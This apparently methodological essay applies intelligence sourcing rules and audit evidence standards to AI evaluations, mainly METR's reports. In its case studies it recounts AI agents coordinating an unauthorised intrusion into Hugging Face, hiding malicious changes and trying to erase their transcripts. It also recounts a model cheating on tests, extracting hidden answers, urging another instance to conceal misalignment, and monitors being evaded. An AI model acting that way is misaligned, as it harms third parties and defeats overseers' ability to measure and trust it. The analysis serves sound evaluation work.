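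Analysts must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption is wrong. The explanation is the more useful part, since readers learn very little from "we assume the logs are complete." An evaluator could instead write: "We assume the logs include every session since 1 March. If the research team's sessions are missing, our estimate covers only customers' use and may be much too low for the company as a whole." This shows readers which finding to doubt and the developer which fact to supply.

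Directive 203 also requires analysts to go beyond naming a source and describe what affects its quality, including its access to the facts, its expertise, its motives, possible bias or deception, and the age of the information. By this standard, "according to OpenAI" is incomplete because the reader can't tell whether the statement came from an engineer who ran the training or from a lawyer who asked an engineer about it.

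The directive treats everything from sources as one category, "underlying intelligence information". This does little harm to analysts, who rarely observe anything themselves, but an AI evaluator that runs its own tests needs to separate those results from what the developer told it. Careful labelling can also become an excuse for not drawing conclusions, which ODNI anticipates by telling analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

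Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets routine procedures for applying these principles. Analysts add a numbered reference whenever the text cites a source or a judgment depends on one, and the reference should lead to the most original source available. This matters when many documents repeat the same claim. The DIA's almost 100 reports on Curveball traced back to one man. Similarly, a developer's release document, its blog post and an employee's answer may all repeat a single internal test, and should then count as one source.

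The directive strongly encourages a "source summary statement", a short passage on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources taken together. It should explain which sources matter most to the key judgments and where the sources support or contradict one another. An honest statement of this kind in the Iraq estimate would have shown readers that the case for mobile plants depended on Curveball, whom no American analyst had questioned, though it would not have stopped him from lying.

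When an analyst relies on a source that leaves no document, such as a phone call or a briefing, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. Evaluators could usefully keep similar records of conversations with a developer's staff, writing down the answer on the same day with the speaker's role and the exact question, and asking the speaker to correct the note. When a crisis forces an agency to publish without full sourcing, it must reissue the product with the sources within 30 days. An evaluator that reports in a hurry could reasonably promise the same.

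AI evaluators should not copy the directive's rule for public releases. ODNI orders agencies to remove sourcing information from products intended for the public because it could expose informants and methods. But the public is one of the main audiences for an AI evaluation, so evaluators need to protect people while still disclosing the kind of source. For example, they can write "an engineer who worked on the training run" and leave out the name.

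### Grading the source and the claim separately

Many intelligence services compress such descriptions into a two-character grade. British naval intelligence developed the system, known as the Admiralty code or NATO system, during the Second World War. A letter grades the source's reliability, based mainly on its past record, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). A number grades the claim's credibility, based mainly on whether other sources confirm it, from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the grader cannot judge reliability or credibility, respectively. For example, A5 marks an improbable claim from a completely reliable source.

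Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular piece of information is true. *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) examines how well such systems work and proposes a list of questions for analysts to ask about their information. One difficulty is that the grades are vague. In the US Army's version, which the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, a C source raises "doubts" and a D source "significant doubts", and both have provided valid information in the past, so two graders could easily give the same source different letters without either breaking a rule.

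Experiments suggest that graders also struggle to keep the two judgments separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite a 1968 study in which graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and a 1978 study indicating that graders may use the source's reliability as a clue to the claim's credibility. Some matching is natural, since reliable sources tend to report true things. But if a grader gives a claim a 1 *because* its source has an A, a reader who sees two good marks will count the same evidence twice.

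The people who receive the codes also interpret them inconsistently. In 1975 Samet, an army researcher, asked US Army captains to judge which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, based on reports with different codes, and separately to assign a probability to each code. In about a third of cases, the answers to the two tasks contradicted each other or left the order unclear.

Kelly and colleagues tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 people without that expertise. The participants saw only the codes, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they were to use it. The letter and the number had about equal influence on most of these ratings. But when analysts rated trustworthiness, they gave more weight to the source in all three comparisons, even though they were asked about the information. An evaluator that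 calls a developer's data "trustworthy" may therefore be expressing trust in the developer without realising it.

The researchers also asked some questions twice to see whether people answered consistently. An earlier study had found that people were less consistent when the letter and number clashed, as in A5. Kelly and colleagues scored consistency differently and did not find this effect, which also disappeared when they rescored the earlier data. They consider the evidence inconclusive. Their experiments did not test whether two graders would give the same source the same letter, which matters more to a team of evaluators who share one record.

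An AI evaluator can assess the source and the claim separately without using letter grades. Outsiders have rarely been able to check a developer's past attestations, so the source's grade would often have to be F, meaning its reliability cannot be judged. A single grade for a company would also hide differences in what its employees know and how they know it. Two fields filled in with words would work better. The source field might read "the engineer who built the dataset, speaking from memory", and the claim field "fits the file dates we saw; no other confirmation". If different people fill them in, a good impression of the engineer is less likely to influence the check of the claim.

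### What the verbs in the Hugging Face report commit METR to

Readers of a published report can't see the evidence record, so they have to reconstruct it from the wording. This is easier with METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack than with most reports, because the investigators use different verbs depending on how they know something.

| Wording | What it refers to | What the investigators vouch for |
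|---|---|---|
| "We identified" | At least 5,855 files that agents had posted on the message board | Their own count, made with search rules they had written |
| "We collaborated with an OpenAI researcher to examine" | About 18.8 million other entries in the same store, which did not look like deliberate communication | An examination they took part in but did not carry out alone |
| "OpenAI stated" | The company had not observed agents successfully creating Hugging Face accounts | Only that OpenAI told them so |
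| "OpenAI attested" | The transcripts were unredacted | That OpenAI gave this assurance, and that they noticed no evidence against it |
| "One researcher noted" | Training had taught agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases | That one employee told them so; looking into it was out of scope |
| "Our understanding is" | OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read the agents' transcripts | Their own belief, on grounds they do not give |
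| "We didn't find cases" | Agents successfully altering earlier entries in their own transcripts | That they searched and found none |
| "We cannot rule out" | A small part of the activity came from models other than HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol | That their evidence leaves this possibility open |

A count is only as good as the rule behind it. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files and ran or inspected far fewer, so they can vouch for the number of files much more than for their contents. The figure of about 700 attackers came from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol. That search covered attacks on Hugging Face's systems and also activities clearly intended to help such attacks, such as looking for the company's leaked passwords online, so it would be wrong to write that 700 agents broke in.

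The joint examination falls between observation and attestation. The investigators' own dataset contained only the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", the agents' usual mark for a message, so they needed an OpenAI researcher's help to examine the rest. The joint examination is stronger evidence than a statement from OpenAI, because the investigators could have objected to what they saw. But nobody read all 18.8 million entries, and METR bases its description of their contents on a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol selected. The record of this finding should also note who wrote the search, who ran it and whether the evaluator saw the raw results. METR doesn't explain any of these here.

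The choice between "stated" and "attested" seems to follow no fixed rule, though "attested" sounds more solemn. METR writes that OpenAI "stated" that it had paused a number of evaluations in early July. In the next sentence, METR writes that OpenAI "attests" that a switch to a fresh copy of the software store on 6 July erased the earlier messages. Both are attestations, and readers should not assume that a senior person signed the second. An evaluator that wants to reserve a word for formal assurances should define the word and name the role of the person who gave them.

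METR sometimes drops a qualification, even in this careful report. The agents had worked out how to calculate the "flag", a piece of data that would prove they had broken into their target. They did not submit it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and notice that they had cheated. In two places METR writes that its "understanding" is that OpenAI ran no such check. But it states this as fact in a footnote, and in the summary it calls the agents' belief incorrect without any qualification. METR may well be right, since OpenAI's staff would know, but a journalist who reads only the summary would report the claim as established fact. With an evidence record, an editor could find every sentence that uses the claim and word them consistently.

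"We didn't find cases" and "we cannot rule out" are easy to confuse. "We didn't find cases" describes the result of a search, so its value depends on whether the search would have found a case if there had been one. For example, some agents tried to make their software environment crash and reset, which would have wiped the recent part of their transcript. The investigators found no successful attempts but admit they might not have been able to see one. They are still fairly confident that none succeeded, because agents discussed many failed attempts on the message board. "We cannot rule out" does not report a search. METR uses it both for the possibility that other models took part and for the possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol lied while helping with the analysis. These may not be equally likely, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone which one to worry about.

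The table has no row for the AI agents that did most of the reading, although many of the findings reached the investigators through them. These agents need a source description, as a human informant would. METR provides much of it by explaining that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second AI agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first account may have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Even if the two had agreed, this would have been weak confirmation, because both ran on the same company's models and read the same material. American intelligence agencies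 now face a similar question, and Federal News Network reports that ODNI has set rules for citing commercial information, including AI-powered services.

The investigators' chart of what the agents were working on hour by hour also depends on layers of judgment. AI agents picked out the important messages in each transcript, another model sorted the messages by project, and the investigators estimated the times from scattered clues. An error at any stage would carry through to the chart. METR repeats beneath such charts that the times are reconstructions and that the numbers could be imprecise. The Iraq estimate did not repeat such warnings about its own chain of judgments.

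The record should also give the sample size behind each claim. METR states in a heading that the agents knew the attack was out of scope, then explains that it looked for this in 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from the 285 it had at the time. It later ran twelve searches on the full set of about 1,300, but these covered other questions. The sample and the quotations support the claim that agents often recognised they were going beyond their task, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the 700 did.

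## Checking material the developer supplies

An evidence record shows where a finding came from, but not whether the material behind it is accurate and complete. A developer's log may have correct entries but lack half the sessions, or include every session with the wrong dates. Financial auditors have detailed rules for this problem because most of their evidence comes from the company whose accounts they are judging.

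The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* requires auditors who rely on information produced by the company to test either whether it is accurate and complete or whether the company's controls, the procedures that prevent errors and omissions, keep it so. For example, an auditor can't accept a list of unpaid invoices just because the finance department seems competent. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500, which many other countries use, has similar requirements.

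An AI evaluator can check a dataset by asking where it came from, who selected it and how, whether it is accurate, whether it is complete, and whether anything could have altered it. It helps to ask these questions in this order because the selection limits what an accuracy check can show. If the developer picked the 50 sessions in which the model behaved best, for example, an evaluator could confirm every detail in them and still learn almost nothing about the rest.

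The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good case for studying these checks because METR described its data work in unusual detail, including what went wrong.

### Where the material came from

Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* summarizes the Board's advice to auditors as understanding the source of the data, so that they can better decide how to test it. For an AI evaluator, this means finding out which system produced a record, when someone copied it, and who ran the search that extracted it.

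The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request datasets, which OpenAI extracted. They could check some of what OpenAI told them about the datasets. For example, OpenAI said it had copied the agents' message board on 20 July, and the latest entries in the copy were from 19 July, which is consistent with that date. For much of the rest, they relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers about how the company had put the datasets together.

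Companies sometimes give auditors information that came from elsewhere, such as a bank statement. When that information is electronic, a new paragraph of AS 1105 requires auditors to understand its original source and how the company received, kept and processed it, and then to test it (PCAOB, 2025). The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. AI evaluators face the same situation when a developer forwards a cloud provider's usage records or another firm's test scores. The developer may not have changed these documents, but the evaluator can't assume they are independent just because they carry another company's name.

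Evaluators can often check a developer's claim better by consulting an outside party directly. The transcripts supported OpenAI's statement that the attack ended on 13 July, but they also came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents' access that day is more useful confirmation, because Hugging Face observed the intrusion itself.

### Who selected it, and how

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. They did not learn until their second visit that OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

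Choosing transcripts for signs of intrusion is a sensible way to find attackers, but the resulting set can't show how common attacking was. In that set, the share of message board agents that joined the attack would be close to 100% whatever the agents as a whole had done. Across all agents on the board, it was about 700 out of 1,200, or 58%. The selected set was most likely to miss agents that used the board but never interacted with Hugging Face.

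For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. It found them with a much simpler search, which selected any transcript from the hacking test, dated 7 to 13 July, that contained the location of the main message board followed by the agents' "zz" mark. The investigators had proposed a similar process. Such a rule is easier to trust than a list of keywords because it leaves little room for judgment and someone else with access to the data could rerun it. The investigators still had to trust that OpenAI had searched all its records.

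The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. This implies that about 180 were in both, and that the second set, though broader, left out about 100 of the original transcripts because they did not match the new search. An agent that helped with the attack but never used the main board could appear in the first set but not the second.

Neither set covers the agents that did not find the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, so the investigators saw only a small minority, chosen for the behaviour under investigation. They could describe how those agents cheated, but without a comparison group they could not show why those agents looked for help when others didn't.

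Selection is harder to notice when the developer supplies a list of incidents. During its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR learned of cases in which OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving inside the company. METR found this reassuring, since a company that detects and shares overt misbehaviour would probably also detect something worse. But METR could learn of an internal incident only if the monitoring caught it and OpenAI shared it. Misbehaviour that a model concealed well would not appear on the list. METR warns that a cleaner record in future could mean that models have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle the question, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

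### Whether it is accurate

The best way to check a record's accuracy is to compare it with a separately made record of the same events. The investigators did this to check when agents acted.

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no time for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. Agents had often learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. The investigators used these known times as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 14:00, took nine steps and then saw 14:10, each step would be placed one minute after the last.

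They tested the method by hiding a fixed point and estimating its time from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Fixed points tend to come in clusters, so the trials mostly covered stretches where the time is easy to estimate.

The investigators then chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. Ten of the actions had times that were fixed points, and these were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten had estimated times, which were accurate to within a few minutes. Because the investigators picked the actions, OpenAI could not offer them only the easy cases. But ten estimates is a small sample. If a quarter of all the estimates were badly wrong, ten random picks would still all look fine about 6% of the time. Together, the two tests justify a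 chart of activity by the hour, but not a claim that one agent acted shortly before another, especially near the start or end of a transcript.

An evaluator that can't check individual records may be able to test the controls on the process that produced them, as auditors do. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body that represents audit firms, points out that a control that uses a computer-generated report is only as effective as the controls over that report's accuracy and completeness. For example, a manager's weekly review of suspicious payments gives little protection if the software leaves half of them off the list.

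The nearest equivalent in AI is to test a developer's monitoring before relying on its reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher working inside Anthropic and playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might with a real model's reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find such an attempt very hard. The exercise is a reason to treat the monitors' incident counts as minimum figures.

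Evaluators can also introduce errors after receiving accurate material. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis for the Hugging Face investigation. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

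The investigators had Sol search all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human about the attack. Sol returned ten cases, and the investigators judged only three to six of them genuine. Ten cases are quick to read, so the false alarms did little harm. But checking the hits doesn't reveal how many genuine cases Sol missed. To estimate that, an evaluator has to read a random sample of the passages the AI rejected, or hide some known examples in the data and count how many it finds. The finding that agents "very rarely" thought of alerting humans depends on the miss rate, which nobody measured in either of these ways.

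### Whether it is complete

Completeness is harder to test than accuracy because an evaluator can't inspect an item it never received. Auditors deal with this by choosing which records to start from. Picking sales from a company's books and looking for the matching delivery notes can expose sales that never happened. To find sales the company left out of its books, an auditor has to start with the delivery notes and look for the matching entries.

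The investigators could work in this second direction because each message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that posted it. On the second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the agents that posted them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the search found the posting agent for only three of those. The investigators told OpenAI that the transcripts they had seemed to contain a minority of the relevant activity and that they could be missing important events.

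OpenAI repeated the test with a more detailed search and found six of the same 15 authors in the transcripts, so the investigators' search had missed half of the matches. It also drew 2,000 new messages, narrowed them to around 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of these. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30%. This was much better evidence than the investigators' three out of 15, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI also had no obvious motive to exaggerate how much it had left out, so its figure is easier to believe than one that made the company look better.

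The test changed what data the investigators could analyse. On 3 August they had asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI had accepted the offer because collecting everything would take much longer. By 12 August, when it sent its own result, OpenAI had collected a fuller set and invited the investigators back to analyse it.

On the third visit they repeated the test on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, again with 100 random messages. The AI agent traced 93 of them to the exact actions that posted them. METR believes the AI agent traced six more to the right agent but not to the action, and it found no agent for the remaining message. (METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it contains a small error, but it also shows one message without an agent.) Three of the messages without an exact action were posted between 30 minutes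 and about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, which suggests that some transcripts stop too early.

It is possible to work out how much a sample of 100 can prove. Suppose the transcripts cover a share *p* of all the messages. The chance that 100 random messages all turn out to be covered is *p* multiplied by itself 100 times, or *p*¹⁰⁰. If *p* is 97%, this chance is about 5%. So when all 100 are covered, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true share is at least about 97%, because a lower share would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. With one miss, the evaluator also has to count the 100 ways in which a single message can fail, and solve

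*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*) = 0.05,

which gives about 95.3%. More misses lower the figure further:

| Messages not traced, out of 100 | Share traced | Lowest true share compatible with the result (95% confidence, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | about 97% |
| 1 | 99% | about 95.3% |
| 2 | 98% | about 93.8% |
| 7 | 93% | about 87% |

METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The row with one miss applies to this claim, so the best estimate is 99%, but the sample alone can rule out only shares below about 95%. METR also believes that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because parts of many transcripts are missing. All seven messages without an exact action count as misses for this claim, so the true share could be as low as 87%. These differences are too small to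 affect the main findings. An evaluator that needed to show at least 99% coverage would have to trace 299 random messages without a miss.

The arithmetic also assumes that every match is correct. The investigators told the AI agent to search exhaustively and to try creative methods if that failed. This was reasonable, since the first search had missed so much, but an agent told to keep trying may eventually report a false match. An evaluator could test for this by adding messages whose authors are certainly not in the set and checking whether the agent reports matches for them.

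Even a large sample cannot show what is missing from the record it was drawn from. Suppose a developer exports 10,000 sessions but forgets another 2,000 that its research team ran. An evaluator compares 100 of the exported sessions with the original logs and finds no errors. The evaluator can be confident that at least 97% of the exported sessions are accurate, but the export contains only 83% of all sessions, and the check would have found no errors even if the developer had forgotten 20,000. To detect the omission, the evaluator needs another source, such as computing bills or session numbers that should be consecutive.

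The investigators' test started from the message board, so it could reveal missing transcripts but not messages missing from the board. Agents had also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through Artifactory, the software store that hosted it. This was consistent with METR's understanding, but METR did not check the figure carefully. If none of the messages elsewhere came from agents in the transcript set, those agents would account for about 94% of the total (99% of 95%). The 99% comes from the investigators' sample, while the 95% rests on OpenAI's word. The resulting figure also leaves out anything agents shared outside Artifactory, which METR's searches suggest was a small minority.

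### Whether anything could have altered it

AS 1105 does not require auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. But if something suggests that a document isn't authentic, or that someone has changed it without telling the auditors, they have to adapt their tests and consider how the problem affects the rest of the audit.

The message test gives some independent support to OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. If OpenAI had cut the passages in which agents posted messages, the investigators could not have traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action. The test gives much less support to the claim that the agents' written reasoning was unredacted, because no second record of that reasoning exists. Comparing the transcripts with the message board would not have shown whether OpenAI had removed a few embarrassing sentences of reasoning.

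The AI agents under investigation could have altered some of the records. The investigators searched for successful changes to the message board and found none. They consider it unlikely that such changes materially affected their copy, but they can't rule it out. An evaluator should therefore ask who or what could have changed a record between the event and the copying, and look for a second copy that the same people or systems couldn't change. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as critical to security.

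The evaluator's own notes need protection too. The investigators wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and on 1 August OpenAI sent it to their outside accounts with other material they had collected. There is no sign that OpenAI changed anything. An evaluator can make this easy to confirm by calculating a hash of each file before it leaves the premises. A hash is a short code that will almost certainly be different if even one character of the file changes. If the evaluator hashes a file only on the day it arrives, they can later confirm that it hasn't changed since then, but not that it was genuine on arrival.

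### What a written assurance can add

Some facts leave no record that an outsider could check, such as what a developer's researchers intended when they trained a model. Auditors have the same difficulty with managers' plans. Under the auditing standard ISA 580, the auditor must obtain written representations before signing off the accounts. These are given in a letter in which managers confirm, for instance, that they have provided all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. The auditor can't rely on the letter alone for any matter it covers. If managers refuse to confirm that they have met these basic responsibilities, the auditor must decline to give an opinion. The letter must also be dated as close as practicable to the auditor's report, so that it is still current.

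METR's "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, from August 2025, was an early attempt at something similar. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists it beside another new method, in which an AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but it would be much weaker evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. METR could not observe the training, so it used the checklist to ask OpenAI about it.

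Because OpenAI had redacted the checklist's wording, readers can learn more from the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR published in November 2025. It lists five assumptions on which METR's conclusion depended and summarises what OpenAI asserted about each. METR adds that it had not independently verified the statements and assumed that they were true. This layout lets readers see what would be in doubt if an assertion turned out to be false. It also lets them look for things that could go wrong even if every assertion is literally true:

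| What OpenAI asserted | What an evaluator could still ask |
|---|---|
| No *direct* training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Could training for another purpose have had this effect? |
| No *known* evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results | Did anyone look for such evidence? |
| METR had received any techniques or tools known to improve performance *drastically* | How large a gain counts as drastic? |
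| OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Would OpenAI tell METR if this changed? |
| The model could not perform security-critical functions without *some* human oversight | How much of the work did the human review? |

The last of METR's five assumptions concerned its forecast of future capabilities. METR reports only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to it, so readers can't tell whether that information supported the forecast strongly, weakly or with reservations.

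METR later extended the method from single models to whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026, it wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning could reveal harmful plans. It obtained statements from the companies that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, along with information about the models' design. It also tested how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be. This follows the auditors' principle, since the companies' statements supported a conclusion that also had other evidence.

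OpenAI updated its answers to key claims in that questionnaire for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second company-wide exercise for August to October 2026. Repeated questionnaires let an evaluator compare a company's answers over time and ask why one has changed. An unannounced change, such as dropping the word "never", may reveal more than the original answer did.

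### How far to believe an attestation

The value of an attestation depends on how likely the developer would be to make it if it were false. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before asking, that there is an 80% chance the developer did not train a model on the test tasks. Of 100 claims with that probability, about 80 would be true and 20 false. If developers attest to 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, they will attest to 76 true claims and 4 false ones. Since 76 of the 80 attested claims are true, an attestation should raise the evaluator's confidence from 80% to 95%.

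Now suppose that developers attest to 80% of false claims, perhaps because the person who answers rarely checks. They then attest to 16 of the 20 false claims as well as the 76 true ones, so about 83% of the 92 attested claims are true. The evaluator has the same signed statement as in the first case but learns almost nothing from it.

A refusal can be more informative than an assurance. In the first case, developers decline to attest to 4 true claims and 16 false ones, so a refusal should lower the evaluator's confidence in a claim from 80% to 20%. In the second case, they decline to attest to 4 of each, so confidence should fall to 50%. A refusal is informative only if the developer normally answers such questions. If a company's lawyers forbid all statements about training data, its refusal to make one is no evidence that the claim is false.

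These percentages are invented, and nobody has checked enough attestations to measure the real ones. But an evaluator can make careless or false assurances less likely by asking for an answer from the engineer who did the work, asking what that person checked, requesting one document that would contradict the answer if it were wrong, and publishing the answer's exact wording. Legal penalties would also help. Managers who mislead an auditor can face prosecution in many countries, whereas a developer that gives an evaluator a wrong answer usually risks little more than its reputation.

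A conclusion that needs several attestations to be true is also usually less certain than any one of them. If it needs five and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, assuming they are independent. At 83% each, it is about 39%. Attestations are rarely independent, since the same few employees may answer every question. For five attestations at 95%, the chance that all are true can be anywhere from 75%, if no two would be false together, to 95%, if they would all be false together. Evaluators who believe the attestations share a source should be more willing to doubt the other four when one turns out to be wrong.

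If the evaluator directly checks three of the five claims and confirms them beyond reasonable doubt, the chance that all five are true rises from 77% to about 90%. It makes sense to start with the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. It considered any time horizon below 20 hours too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The projection starts from the measured value, so if OpenAI had known of an undisclosed technique that made the true horizon 10% longer, the worst case would have risen to less than 15 hours and the conclusion would have held. A technique that added 50% would have raised the worst case to about 20 hours, METR's threshold. OpenAI's assurance covered techniques that improve performance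 "drastically", and readers can't tell whether a 50% gain would have qualified.

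## What the evaluator's own tests can show

METR's worst case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max started from a number that METR had measured itself by running the model on software tasks, so nobody had to attest to it. But METR's readers wanted to know whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Even when an evaluator observes a score directly, it takes several inferences to get from that score to a claim about risk.

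### From a score to a claim about harm

Suppose an evaluator lets a model attack a practice network 100 times, and the scoring program records 30 break-ins. The evaluator has observed one version of the model, with certain tools and a certain budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. To reach a conclusion about harm, it has to make four steps:

1. *From the setup to the score.* The 30 break-ins have to be real. The model may have exploited a bug in the scoring program or seen the answers in training, which would make the score too high. A missing file may have made some attacks impossible, which would make it too low.
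2. *From the score to the capability.* The evaluator infers how the model would do on real networks with the best tools and a generous budget. The inference fails if the model refused some tasks, ran out of tokens or held back on purpose, or if real networks are harder.
3. *From the capability to behaviour in use.* A model that can break into networks may never do so, because nobody asks it to or because safeguards stop it. It may also do so when nobody asked. And the developer may release a different version from the one the evaluator tested.
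4. *From behaviour to harm.* Defenders may notice a break-in before it does any damage. On the other hand, a rare fault can do a great deal of damage in a product with millions of users.

A score can be a poor guide to capability because models are much better at some kinds of work than others. In a note published by METR, a lead researcher on its time-horizon work reports that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. A model with a time horizon of five hours on software might then have a horizon of three to eight minutes on work that involves viewing a screen and clicking. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained and well defined, whereas an employee's work often depends on knowing a project's history.

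Developers can study behaviour in use more directly than outsiders can. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how OpenAI replayed real conversations with an earlier model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responding instead. In about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, the new model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. An outside evaluator has no such conversations to replay, so this rate has to come from the developer.

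### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into problems before METR had a usable score. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR runs it on tasks for which it knows or estimates how long a skilled human would need. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For a very capable model, the estimate depends mostly on the longest tasks, but even after METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more.

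METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
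|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | The model gets credit for work it did not do |

The intervals account for the limited number of tasks but not for METR's choice of treatment, which moved the estimate by a factor of more than 20. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40" would therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

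If a model cheats mostly on tasks that it can't solve honestly, leaving out the cheating runs makes the model look better than it is, because doing so removes likely failures and keeps the successes.

How an evaluator should treat cheating also depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model can do a researcher's work, the evaluator should count cheating as failure, because an employer has no use for a program that passes the tests without doing the task. If the concern is that the model will get around restrictions, the cheating may be more informative than the honest solutions. METR adds that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different rate from the same model.

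An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had caused a milder version of this problem. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for it was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

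Because METR had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, it based its verdict on other evidence. The main claims in its summary, which OpenAI reviewed before publication, rest on different kinds of support:

- *Direct observation:* The model cheated in METR's tests and often reasoned about the test environment. The three time horizons are calculations from these runs.
- *Developer-supplied material:* OpenAI provided the other benchmark scores and told METR about incidents inside the company. In some of these, the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its developer did not intend.
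- *Inference:* METR's verdict that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art goes further than either kind of evidence, as do its conclusions about automated research and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

In one sentence, METR cites its own observations and OpenAI's incidents together as evidence of the model's "overt undesirable propensities", including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR plainly observed the cheating directly, but the only concealment it describes comes from OpenAI's incidents. Separate sentences would have shown which source supported each claim.

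METR based its verdict partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which shows what to expect from a typical new model but not whether this one is an exception. The only evidence on that question was OpenAI's scores and the measurements that METR did not trust. METR could have checked OpenAI's scores by rerunning one or two of the benchmarks, but its summary doesn't mention doing so.

METR also chose to measure what the model could do rather than what it tends to do, because it believes limited capability is currently the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. This is reasonable while models clearly lack the necessary capability, since it avoids the difficult task of inferring behaviour from capability. Once models no longer clearly lack it, conclusions about this risk will need evidence about their behaviour.

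### Choosing a setup that fits the claim

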